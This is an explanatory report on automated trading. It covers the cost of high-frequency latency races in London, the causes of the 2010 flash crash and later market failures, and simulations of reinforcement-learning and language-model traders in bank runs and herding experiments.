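The saving came from a fall in market makers' losses to better-informed traders, which shrank by 0.53 basis points for every $100 drop in the value traded per message, the researchers' measure of automation. The researchers had expected the saving to come from programs competing with human market makers and reducing their profits. Investors received 0.18 basis points of the gain, and the market makers kept 0.35. The most likely explanation is that programs withdrew outdated quotes sooner than people had, and that too few firms yet had good programs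 for competition to pass on the whole gain. Faster decisions helped because the information also arrived faster, as with the warehouse manager's fresh reports.

Markets were calm and mostly rising in 2003, and Hendershott and colleagues warned that firms might switch off their programs in a sharp fall. The later flash crashes are therefore an important test. Their measure also covers far more than high-frequency trading, including the programs that pension funds use to split a large order into small pieces, which floor brokers used to do by hand.

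*High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) uses Nasdaq data to study high-frequency traders. It divides price movements into permanent changes and temporary errors. If good news raises a share from £10 to £10.10 and the price stays there, the change is permanent. If a fund's large sale pushes the share down to £9.95 and the price soon recovers, the fall was an error. A trader who buys early in the rise, or near the bottom of the fall, moves the price towards its lasting value.

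One study found that high-frequency traders made markets more efficient overall, including on the most volatile days, and that the direction of their trades predicted price changes over the next few seconds. CFA Institute, the investment profession's main training body, commented on an earlier version of the study in its *ECB Report* (2013). It took the result as further evidence that such trading has a "broadly benign to positive effect", though not necessarily at all times.

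High-frequency traders made prices more accurate through orders that took other people's quotes. When they posted quotes of their own, they tended to lose to better-informed traders. The finding is hard to use against critics of the speed race, because a program that takes a stale quote after public news is also trading in the direction of a permanent price change. That trade counts as making the price more accurate even if five other programs would have made the same trade a few millionths of a second later.

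### Finding the losers

An ordinary exchange record shows only the orders, trades and cancellations that took effect. If five programs try to buy the same 1,000 shares and one succeeds, the record contains one trade and no trace of the four failed attempts. Researchers using it can see when two prices were inconsistent, but cannot tell whether anyone was fast enough to profit.

Aquilina and colleagues identified the firms that arrived too late by obtaining the messages between traders and the exchange. A firm too late to buy gets a reply that its order has expired, and one too late to cancel gets an error message. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of the three researchers had worked on the project, used its legal powers to obtain 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange. The messages cover the companies in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in the autumn of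 2015.

To count as a race, an episode had to meet four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- At least one of them tried to trade, as opposed to cancelling a quote.
- At least one attempt succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), with an upper limit of 500.

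The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, only about four pairs a day would have landed within 500 microseconds of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the average margin was 79. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about a fifth of its trading.

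Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of losses. Their share of losses was so high because slower firms were seldom fast enough to be counted as competitors. Four of the six specialised in taking other firms' quotes. They took 57% of the value traded in races but had posted only 11% of it. Firms outside the top six had posted 58% and took about 20%, so on balance the fastest firms were trading against slower ones.

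Speed could also protect market makers by helping them cancel stale quotes. It did so only to a limited extent in London, where about 90% of races ended with someone taking the quote. Even market makers in the top six lost an average of 1.70 basis points on quotes that others took from them in races, compared with 1.93 for the rest. Firms outside the top six tried to cancel during the race less than 8% of the time. The researchers' best guess is that a slower firm has already received notice of the trade by the time it works out that its quote is stale.

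### What the races cost investors

The average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly one in five races when the researchers valued the shares a second later. Total race profits were 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. A cost of about 0.5 basis points is about 50p on a £10,000 trade.

The effective half-spread on the same trade was about £3.17, so Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. They think households can ignore the cost of the races when planning for retirement, but a fund that trades £1 billion outside races would pay £53,400.

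The 17% figure is based on the assumption that market makers would pass on everything they saved. The New York episode shows that they do not always do so. In London in 2015, however, they kept only about 0.23 basis points on trades outside races after accounting for later price movements, so there was little sign of the market power that might have let them keep the savings.

How to define a race is a larger source of uncertainty:

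| What counts as a race | Share of trading value | Cost on £10,000 traded outside races | Saving if races ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more participants within 50 microseconds | 10% | 22p | 7% |
| Three or more participants within the main estimate's window | 12% | 33p | 10% |
| Main estimate | 21% | 53p | 17% |
| Two or more participants within 500 microseconds | 35% | 92p | 28% |
| Two or more participants within 3 milliseconds | 44% | £1.31 | 42% |

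A narrow window misses firms that were racing with slightly slower equipment. A wide one may include traders who were responding to the first trade rather than to the news behind it. Windows of any width miss firms that saw they were too late and sent no message. The main estimate looks like a sensible middle figure, but half or double that figure would still be within the range.

Extending the main estimate to the world's stock exchanges gives race profits of about $4.8 billion in 2018, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This assumes that other exchanges resemble London's, which may not hold in the United States, where 16 exchanges traded the same shares and a price change on one could set off races on the other 15. The total excludes currencies, government bonds, futures and options, which also trade electronically.

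### Shorter windows, same profits

If the race to trade first gradually used up the opportunities for profit, the spending on it would be temporary and would lead to better markets. Budish, Cramton and Shim examined this with two investments that follow the S&P 500: a futures contract and a fund that holds the index's shares. Their prices move together over longer periods but not from one millisecond to the next, because one price moves before the other. A program that detects the first move can buy the cheaper investment and sell the more expensive one.

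The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. The profit per opportunity stayed the same. Aquilina and colleagues cite the researchers' estimate that the opportunities in this one pair of investments were worth about $75 million a year.

The result makes sense because the profit from each opportunity depends on how far the first price jumps, and the number of opportunities depends on how often it jumps. Faster equipment affects neither and only raises the speed a firm needs to win, as in the contest between A and B, where making effort easier left both sides with the same net return. In slides for a talk, Budish (2016) wrote that the arbitrage "looks like a 'constant'".

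Investors benefited somewhat from the shorter windows because the two prices were out of line for less time. If there were 1,000 such opportunities in a trading day of six and a half hours, the prices would have been out of line for 97 seconds a day in 2005 and 7 seconds in 2011. Someone who traded at a random moment would have met a stale price about 0.4% of the time in 2005 and 0.03% in 2011. This improvement is small, and any further gain must be even smaller because only 7 seconds a day are left to eliminate.

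### Is the race wasteful?

The abstract of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, Chicago Booth, 2011) describes a "never-ending socially-wasteful arms race for speed". The evidence supports a narrower version of that claim.

The $5 billion a year is the prize, and much of it is a transfer. When a program takes a stale quote, money moves from one firm to another, and wider spreads then pass the cost on to investors. The waste, in Tullock's sense, is what firms spend on winning, including microwave links, undersea cables, specialised chips and engineers who could be doing other work. Aquilina and colleagues measured the prize but not this spending. Six equal rivals in Tullock's lottery would spend five sixths of the prize, or about $4 billion. The actual waste could be much lower, partly because exchanges charge firms for fast data and for space beside the exchanges'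 computers, and any profit in those fees is another transfer.

Trading became much cheaper over the same decades, as defenders of high-frequency trading can point out. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading brought clear improvements on the whole. The spreads they measured in 2015 already included the cost of races, so investors who benefited from the fall in spreads did so even after paying the winners. But most of that fall happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. About a decade before the study appeared, firms measured races in milliseconds, and they now measure them in microseconds and nanoseconds. The earlier savings are therefore good evidence that replacing clerks with software made trading cheaper, but weak evidence that the thousandfold increase in speed that followed did so.

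Some evidence does favour speed at a finer scale. Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) found that more low-latency activity (trading that depends on very fast reactions) on Nasdaq increased the number of shares on offer and reduced short-term volatility. They concluded that, under the existing market structure, more of this activity need not harm long-term investors. Their study does not show that investors gain when the fastest trader wins a race by 5 microseconds instead of 50. They also took as given the rule that exchanges handle messages one at a time, which creates these races.

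That rule matters because the cost to investors and the waste of resources have different causes. If every firm agreed to use equipment half as fast, they could save money on cables and chips, but someone would still arrive first and investors would still pay their 50p. If exchanges instead grouped orders that arrived close together into a single auction, as Budish, Cramton and Shim propose, firms could keep their trading programs and would have much less reason to race. Automated trading can therefore be defended without defending the race, and the benefits reported in the New York study do not depend on firms being microseconds faster than one another.

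The profits available from races also limit how much firms waste on them, since firms will not keep spending more than they expect to win. Profits of $4.8 billion at 0.42 basis points imply about $114 trillion of share trading a year, so saving one basis point on all of it would be worth $11.4 billion. The 2003 change in New York alone saved 0.17 basis points on the largest stocks, roughly a third of what races cost investors in London 12 years later. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different markets, but a few improvements of that size would outweigh all the profits from races. Overall, automated trading has probably made ordinary share trading more efficient, even though the races cost investors money.

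The London figures are more than ten years old, and the technology has since changed. In 2021 there were reports of dedicated satellite links between trading centres in North America, Europe and Asia. If the pattern of 2005 to 2011 has continued, faster equipment will have shortened the races without reducing the total profits from them. Trading volume is a better guide to those profits than equipment speed, since it accounted for about 81% of their daily variation in the London data. The same method gives an estimate of about $7 billion for worldwide race profits in 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy trading and large price swings.

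## What caused the flash crashes, and did speed make them worse?

Most of the evidence that automation made trading cheaper comes from ordinary days, not days like 6 May 2010. That day, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, although no news explained either move. This was a flash crash, a very large price fall that happens and mostly reverses within minutes. A large automated sale in a market already short of buyers most likely set it off. The fastest traders did not start the fall, but they probably made it steeper.

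### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 index or protect themselves against a fall in it. One contract was worth about $55,000, and it traded only electronically, on a single exchange in Chicago. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. They released preliminary findings within two weeks and a full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the full report, which the timeline below follows. The Accenture prices come from a different paper with the same title, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016).

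| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:41 | Fast traders, other intermediaries, long-term buyers and arbitrageurs absorb the sales |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated, and the price falls faster |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings |
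| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level; the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:46–2:50 | Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, go from $39.98 to one cent and back to $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The seller was Waddell & Reed, which wanted to protect shares it already owned. Its timing was poor because prices had been falling and buyers dwindling all day. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related investments, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the now-cheaper E-minis and selling the index's shares, or a fund that holds those shares.

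The worst prices for single companies came after the E-mini had started to recover. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it drops to a set price. When there were no real buyers for some shares, these orders were filled at stub quotes, placeholder bids, such as one cent, that market makers never expect anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. E-mini traders had no duty to keep quoting. Some market makers in shares did, but they could meet it with a one-cent bid that helped no seller.

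### Why the sale sped up

Waddell & Reed's program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took. Linking sales to volume usually makes sense because a busy market normally has more buyers. But volume can also rise without more buyers, when traders pass the same contracts around.

Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does, and intermediaries resell each of the program's contracts *m* times within the minute. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, total volume is 10,000 + (1 + *m*)*S*. The program sells 9% of that total in the next minute, so its own sales raise its next target. In the earlier feedback formula for falling prices, *g* is now 0.09 × (1 + *m*).

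| Times each contract is resold | Where the program's sales settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 989 a minute |
| 5 | 1,957 a minute |
| 8 | 4,737 a minute |
| 11 | They never settle, and keep growing towards 8% a minute |

The sales grow without bound once *m* passes about 10.1. A price limit would have broken the loop by making the program stop selling when buyers ran out. A time limit that spread the sale over the day would also have broken it.

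The program sold very fast, getting through about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause on 6 May, or roughly 2,600 a minute. At the average volume of the previous three days, about 5,900 contracts a minute, a 9% target would have meant about 530 sales a minute, and the whole order would have taken well over two hours. The official report noted that the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume.

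It is unclear how much of the extra volume came from the program's own sales, because many other people were also trading heavily. The size of the sale cannot explain the crash by itself. After the pause, once buyers had returned, the program sold its other 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, at more than twice the earlier rate, while the price was rising.

### What the fastest traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records identifying the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. This let them separate intermediaries, which traded all day without building up a position, from accounts that were net buyers or sellers. They classified the intermediaries by their behaviour on 3 to 5 May, so an account's trading during the crash could not affect whether it counted as one.

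| Category | Definition | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume, 3–5 May | Share of volume, 6 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active intermediaries | 16 | 34.2% | 28.6% |
| Market makers | All other intermediaries | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | Net purchases of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | Net sales of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
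| Opportunistic traders | Everyone else, including many arbitrageurs | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Small traders | Fewer than 10 contracts | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The 16 high-frequency traders kept trading. Their share of volume fell, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded about 75% more contracts than on the previous days. But they never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. While the price was falling, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Opportunistic traders bought most of those extra contracts, and many of them were probably selling shares at the same time.

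Kirilenko and colleagues then compared each group's purchases with price changes, second by second. Normally, when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible step, high-frequency traders bought a net 31 or so contracts in that second, and they sold about as many when it fell. Market makers did the reverse, buying about 15 when the price dropped a tick. During the crash, the high-frequency traders' pattern did not change significantly. Market makers bought only about one contract per tick in the same second as a price drop, and bought several seconds later instead.

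High-frequency traders also tended to trade just before the price moved. On ordinary days they accounted for 34% of all sales that accepted another trader's bid, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the best bid dropped. On 6 May the figures were 26% and 39%. This pattern resembles latency arbitrage more than traditional market making, and suggests the fastest firms were still taking out-of-date quotes as the market fell.

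The finding of "no change" is weak because a change of a third in the high-frequency traders' response could easily have escaped notice. Prices fell for less than 14 minutes, and the estimated change in response has a margin of error of about 14 contracts per tick, against a normal response of 31. The records also contain only completed trades, so they would not show whether a firm had cancelled half its bids while trading in its usual pattern.

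### A steady rule in a falling market

Traders who behave as usual can still make a crash worse. A high-frequency trader keeps its holdings small, so it sells when it has bought more than it wants. On a normal day, other traders' bids absorb the sale. Shortly before trading paused, these firms sold about 2,000 contracts, nearly twice the buy orders that remained at the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these sales coincided with significant further price falls, while slower market makers held what they had bought until after the pause.

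So the fast traders could have deepened the crash without causing it. The same firms had traded the same way all week, so the market would probably have had a bad afternoon but no flash crash if the large sale hadn't happened. Once the sale began, their habit of reselling within seconds used up scarce bids and added volume, which raised the selling program's target. Both the selling program and the traders' software followed their instructions. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can rerun the day with slower intermediaries. Slower firms with equally small limits on their holdings might have reached those limits and stopped buying sooner.

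A simulation by Aldrich and colleagues gives some support to the view that speed made the crashes worse. It contains two high-frequency traders and one agent who represents everyone else, and the chance of a flash crash depends on how many fast traders are taking other people's quotes relative to slower, fundamental traders. The simulation shows that this mechanism is possible, but not that it operated in the actual crashes. The same researchers also found that on 9 August 2011 the Chicago exchange handled a record number of messages in similarly tense conditions without a comparable plunge, so heavy electronic traffic is not enough to cause one.

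Evidence from many smaller shocks supports the same conclusion. *High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that high-frequency traders, on average, steadied shares during extreme moves by absorbing other people's orders, and found little evidence that they caused such moves. But they helped only when a single share moved sharply, and when several did so at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied. An earlier version, summarised in FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, used Nasdaq trading from 2008 and 2009 and concluded more favourably that these firms stabilise markets.

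The difference makes sense for firms with tight risk limits. A firm can buy a single plunging share and offset the risk elsewhere, but when everything plunges, all its positions lose money together and every rival wants to sell too. The pattern fits the forecast that automated traders will absorb small shocks and amplify large ones, although the traders in this study were far simpler than current AI.

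### Fake orders and separate markets

In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. According to the complaint, Sarao's program typically added 600 E-mini sell orders at each of four prices above the market, 2,400 in all. Other traders might have taken them as a sign that heavy selling was coming.

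Aldrich and colleagues confirmed that the order book was unusually lopsided in the half hour before the crash, but it had been similarly lopsided on days in late April and early May without a crash. They then measured how prices moved in the five seconds after such imbalances on 34 days. An extra 2,400 sell orders at those distances was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points. During the crash, the market fell about 500 basis points, roughly 37,000 times as much. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but his plea doesn't establish that his orders caused the crash.

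An average over 34 days could miss an unusual effect on one of them. Sarao could have contributed if other firms' programs monitored distant sell orders and withdrew from the market in response. Aldrich and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They think the market may have been so close to a tipping point that any of millions of actions could have started the fall, in which case identifying a single trigger explains very little.

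Fragmentation is a better supported addition to the official account. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose paper is also called *The Flash Crash*, report what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally a large seller of E-minis also draws on buyers of shares, because arbitrageurs connect the two markets. When arbitrageurs stop trading, the seller has only the buyers in Chicago. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, one of the two researchers compared the breakdown to the mild waves that precede an earthquake's damaging ones. They estimate that the breakdown came at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause.

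Aldrich and colleagues found that orders in New Jersey for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 kept responding to E-mini prices within about eight milliseconds until trading stopped, so messages were still getting through between the markets. They suspect that arbitrageurs instead reached the position limits set with their clearing firms, which guarantee their trades. The arbitrageurs had bought E-minis and sold shares all the way down, and without a rebound, they had no chance to unwind those positions. If Aldrich and colleagues are right, the arbitrageurs needed more capital, and faster connections would not have helped.

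Fragmentation may also explain which funds fell most. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Madhavan's finding that the exchange-traded funds whose prices fell to stub quotes had their trading split among more venues than other funds did.

### Five seconds

The five-second pause came from a safeguard that stops trading when a chain of stop-loss orders would push the price too far, which for the E-mini meant six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during it, and an auction set the reopening price. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said the pause let buyers return, which led to the rally in shares. The price rebounded almost immediately, which is consistent with that explanation.

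Other parts of the market took longer to recover. For at least eight minutes after the pause, Aldrich and colleagues found no sign that orders for the index fund were following the E-mini. For about three minutes, the fund traded at a premium that reached at least five index points, a gap that arbitrageurs would normally close in milliseconds. Because the pause covered only the E-mini, it did not stop Accenture's shares from falling to one cent, more than three minutes after the E-mini reopened.

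Aldrich and colleagues also noticed that public reports of trades in the fund had been arriving increasingly late since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the data feed began to label those reports as late, and prices recovered. Firms may have stayed out of the market because they distrusted the data, then returned once they knew which prices were old. The researchers call this idea preliminary, and the delays may simply have been caused by frantic trading. With only one pause and one recovery to study, it is hard to tell how much the pause and the labels each contributed to the recovery.

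### Three other failures

On 1 August 2012, the speed of automated trading directly harmed Knight Capital, one of the largest US share-trading firms. Knight had updated its software for a new exchange programme that opened that morning, but a technician had missed one of eight servers. The old code on that server kept sending orders without registering that the market had already filled them. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second, and the firm lost about $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. A clerk following the same wrong instruction by telephone could have made only a tiny fraction of those trades before someone noticed. The loss didn't depend on trading programs racing or copying one another, although other firms'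 programs presumably profited from it.

The market for US government bonds had a flash event in the opposite direction on 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning, prices jumped and the yield on ten-year bonds dropped by about 0.16 percentage points, then both returned. Five US agencies investigated and found no single cause. Here too, high-frequency firms kept trading but were unwilling to hold much. Their share of volume rose, but they offered smaller quantities, while banks widened their spreads and at times stopped offering to sell. The event showed that one of the world's most heavily traded markets could lose its depth in minutes without a large seller like Waddell & Reed causing it.

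Silver fell much further and more slowly. Its price doubled in 2025, rose by more than half in January 2026 and then dropped by about 30% in a single day. *Boom and bust of the recent silver and gold rush* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, attributes the swings to small investors' enthusiasm and to forced selling. Expectations about the dollar and interest rates also shifted around the same time, but hardly enough to justify the fall.

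Some of the selling came from leveraged funds, which promise a multiple of each day's price change. Like the indebted fund in the earlier example, they must sell after a fall to restore their ratio of exposure to investors' money. If a fund has 100 of investors' money and 200 of exposure to silver, a 30% fall leaves it with 40 of investors' money and 140 of exposure. It must then sell 60, or 43% of its remaining exposure, to get back to a ratio of two to one. These funds must also buy when silver rises, so they had helped push the price up. According to BIS, a measure of their effect on the silver market had doubled during 2025.

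Trend followers, whose programs buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, also cut their holdings. Falling prices triggered margin calls, which are demands for more cash to cover losses, and several exchanges raised their required deposits. Investors without the cash had to sell. Dealers bought from them, unlike in the E-mini, where buyers had vanished. None of this depended on trading within microseconds. Leveraged funds rebalance once a day, using a rule that a manager could apply with a calculator.

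### Larger, more frequent or only quicker?

The Dow's worst one-day fall came long before high-frequency trading. On 19 October 1987 the index lost 22.6%, after sharp falls the week before, and it took about two years to regain its earlier peak. People on trading floors and telephones handled most of the orders, but many were following a formula known as portfolio insurance, under which large investors sold futures as share prices fell. Their sales lowered prices further, which led to more sales under the formula, much as happens when a leveraged fund sells into a falling market.

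In 2010 the E-mini lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause, or about 1.4% a minute. In 1987 the Dow fell an average of about 0.06% a minute over the trading day. By that rough measure the 2010 crash was about 25 times as fast, but the market fell only 9% to 10% below its opening level that day. Automation has clearly made crashes faster. There is no sign in these cases that it has made them larger, since the two deepest falls, in 1987 and 2026, came from rules that forced people to sell into a falling market and would have done so even at human speed.

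This comparison can't isolate the effect of speed, because other things changed too. Regulators introduced market-wide trading halts after 1987, banks and brokers hold different amounts of capital than they did then, and the bad news was different. A fast market without those protections might have fallen further.

It is harder still to judge whether crashes have become more frequent. Very short ones probably have. Flash events have since hit several kinds of fast electronic market, including the market for the pound on 7 October 2016, and a plausible reason is that a program can exhaust a market's bids before slower buyers notice. But records from earlier markets are much coarser, and a three-minute fall in 1975 may have left only a few odd prices. A few famous cases are also not enough to show whether large crashes of all lengths have become more common.

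### What a quick recovery proves

When share prices recover within minutes, the fall almost certainly didn't reflect a change in what investors thought the companies were worth. Buyers had the money, but they were too slow, too cautious or in the wrong market. This is reassuring about the economy, because a price that lasted four minutes didn't force any company to cut jobs. The cause of silver's fall is less clear. Its price rose 50% and then fell 30%, which left it only about 5% above its level at the start of the year, so some of the fall may have corrected an excessive rise.

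People who sold at the bottom do not get their money back when prices recover. Suppose an investor owns a share worth $40 and leaves a stop-loss order at $36. In the crash the share sells for $20 because no one is bidding more, and ten minutes later the price is back at $39.50. The investor has lost $19.50 and the buyer has gained it. After 6 May the exchanges cancelled trades that were at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. That rule would have cancelled a sale at $15 but not this one, which was only 50% away. Cancellation also hurt anyone who had bought at $15 and already resold the share, because they then owed a share they no longer had.

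Large sellers can lose heavily as well. Menkveld and Yueshen found that a flash crash can be extremely costly for a seller who depends on the buyers in one market, and Waddell & Reed sold almost half its order as prices fell. Knight's loss came instead from its own error. Most of the shares the error disturbed soon traded normally again, but the firm needed a $400 million rescue within days and agreed to a takeover before the end of the year.

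The timing was also lucky, because the E-mini reached its low an hour and a quarter before the stock market closed, which left time for prices to recover. Funds use closing prices to value their holdings, and lenders use them to calculate margin calls. The same fall at 3:58 p.m. could therefore have set off forced sales that evening and the next morning, even if every trader had known by then that the prices were wrong.

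## Would AI traders that learn or reason make market panics more likely?

The programs behind the flash crashes followed fixed rules. Waddell & Reed's selling program could not learn from the effect of its own sales, and it took no account of why prices were falling. Newer AI traders can learn from their trades, reason about price changes, or both. Outsiders cannot tell which firms use which algorithms, so real markets offer little evidence about these traders, and researchers have tested them in simulated markets. Some pull their money out of sound funds, inflate bubbles or learn to exploit other investors, while others trade more calmly than people do. The results depend heavily on the model and on the rules of the simulation. Few firms yet let such systems trade on their own.

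### Learning from payoffs, reasoning from a prompt

A reinforcement-learning trader learns by trial and error. In Q-learning, a simple version common in these experiments, the program keeps a table of the estimated payoff from each action in each situation. After every decision, it moves the entry for that action and situation part of the way towards the actual payoff. With a learning rate of 10%, an entry of 1.50 for holding a share falls to 1.35 after a payoff of 0. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry. It sometimes acts at random to gather information, but less often as training goes on.

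A language-model trader takes a written description of its situation and generates an explanation and a decision. It needs no practice in the market it trades in, because its training text includes books, news and online discussion that cover interest rates and bank runs. That text also contains many human mistakes about money.

### Runs on a sound fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, gave both kinds of trader the same decision. A mutual fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can redeem their shares now for 1. The fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay each of them, so the investors who stay bear the cost of the sales. What the fund earns later depends on its strength, θ, which ranges from 0.4 to 1. If W other investors redeem, staying pays:

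2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

| Strength of the fund | Staying pays, if nobody else redeems | If 15 others redeem | If 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ = 0.45) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Middling (θ = 0.6) | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| Strong (θ = 0.8) | 1.60 | 1.43 | 1.05 |

Since redeeming always pays 1, investors should redeem if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.76, whatever other investors do. Between those values, the better choice depends on what the others do, so a run can destroy a fund that would have paid more than 1 if investors had stayed.

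The researchers trained the Q-learning investors for 500,000 episodes and repeated the training 25 times. At first, θ determined the fund's return exactly, and the learners behaved sensibly, all redeeming below a cutoff in the middle range of θ and all staying above it. The researchers then made θ the probability that the fund would pay its full return, and investors who stayed got nothing if it defaulted. The average payoff was unchanged, so an investor who cared only about averages would have behaved as before. But the learners now redeemed together even from funds strong enough to be worth holding whatever the others did.

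The cause is a flaw in how they learn. Suppose θ is 0.8 and the other 29 investors redeem, so that staying pays 1.05 on average. A single default, which happens a fifth of the time, cuts a correct estimate of 1.05 to 0.94, and the learner then prefers to redeem. When it redeems, it doesn't learn what staying would have paid, so its estimate remains too low until random experiments correct it, and those become rarer. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and afterwards avoids cold stoves too. With a learning rate of 1% instead of 10%, the same default would have lowered the estimate only to 1.04. A firm could use a lower rate to make its traders react less to a single default, but they would also be slower to notice when a fund really weakened.

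To test language-model investors, the researchers sent the same prompt separately to 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 model, with randomness set to the minimum. None redeemed from a strong fund, and default risk made little difference because they reasoned from average payoffs. In the middle range, some redeemed and others stayed. In their written reasoning, they made different guesses about what the other investors would do, and nothing in the prompt favoured one guess over another. Such a split does less damage than a run. With θ at 0.6 and 15 investors redeeming, those who stay still earn 1.07. But the fund manager cannot know in advance how much cash to keep.

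The copies became more consistent when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. They then redeemed when θ was below roughly the cutoff that theory predicts for these payoffs, about 0.57. This complicates the common worry that shared data will make AI investors act in unison, because the copies disagreed when they had identical information. The Q-learners fit the worry better. Without default risk, a slight weakening of the fund around their cutoff raised redemptions from none to all 30, much as Danielsson and Uthemann's model predicts for investors with precise information.

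### Depositors who can see the bank weakening

Each language model in the fund game made a single decision, without seeing anyone else leave. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, instead simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all running the same model, who could stay or withdraw in each of 12 rounds. Before each decision, they saw the bank's financial position from the previous round. The bank paid withdrawals first from cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so every withdrawal weakened it for the remaining depositors.

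The researchers tested seven recent models, including versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, in five runs each. The bank would have survived if enough depositors had stayed, but it failed in 27 of the 35 runs (77%). With four of the models, it failed in every run. In a second game, creditors chose whether to renew their loans to a company, and the company defaulted in 83% of runs.

The choice of model partly explains why this seems to contradict the calmer fund results. Only DeepSeek's model saved the bank in all five runs, and Anand and colleagues had used an earlier DeepSeek model. But the same DeepSeek model lost the company every time in the lending game, so it isn't steady in general.

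The way depositors expressed their decisions may also have made failure more likely. Each reported a probability of withdrawing, which the simulation used to decide at random whether they withdrew. A depositor who reports 10% in every round has a 72% chance of withdrawing at least once in 12 rounds. A person who felt 90% sure that the bank was safe would probably leave the money there.

The 77% failure rate is not an estimate of how often real banks would fail, because Fu and colleagues deliberately chose a bank close to its tipping point and had no human depositors to compare with the models. When they made conditions easier for four of the models, the bank still failed in 17 of 20 runs, which suggests that the problem is not confined to one exact setting. Failures dropped to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members committed their deposits and had to give notice before leaving.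 Letting the bank pay depositors to stay reduced failures only to 46%, partly because the promised payments added to its debts.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

Herding, in which traders copy one another, could also cause panics. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested this by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino ran in 2009 with 32 financial professionals. Each participant receives a private clue about whether an asset has a high or low value, sees the earlier trades and then makes a decision. Economists call it an information cascade when participants ignore their own clues because of what others have done.

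Hansen and Lee, of the US Federal Reserve, tested two Claude models, a Llama model and Amazon's Nova Pro. Across versions of the experiment, the models acted on their private clues in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the models ignored their clues, they tended to trade against the crowd, which would dampen a price swing.

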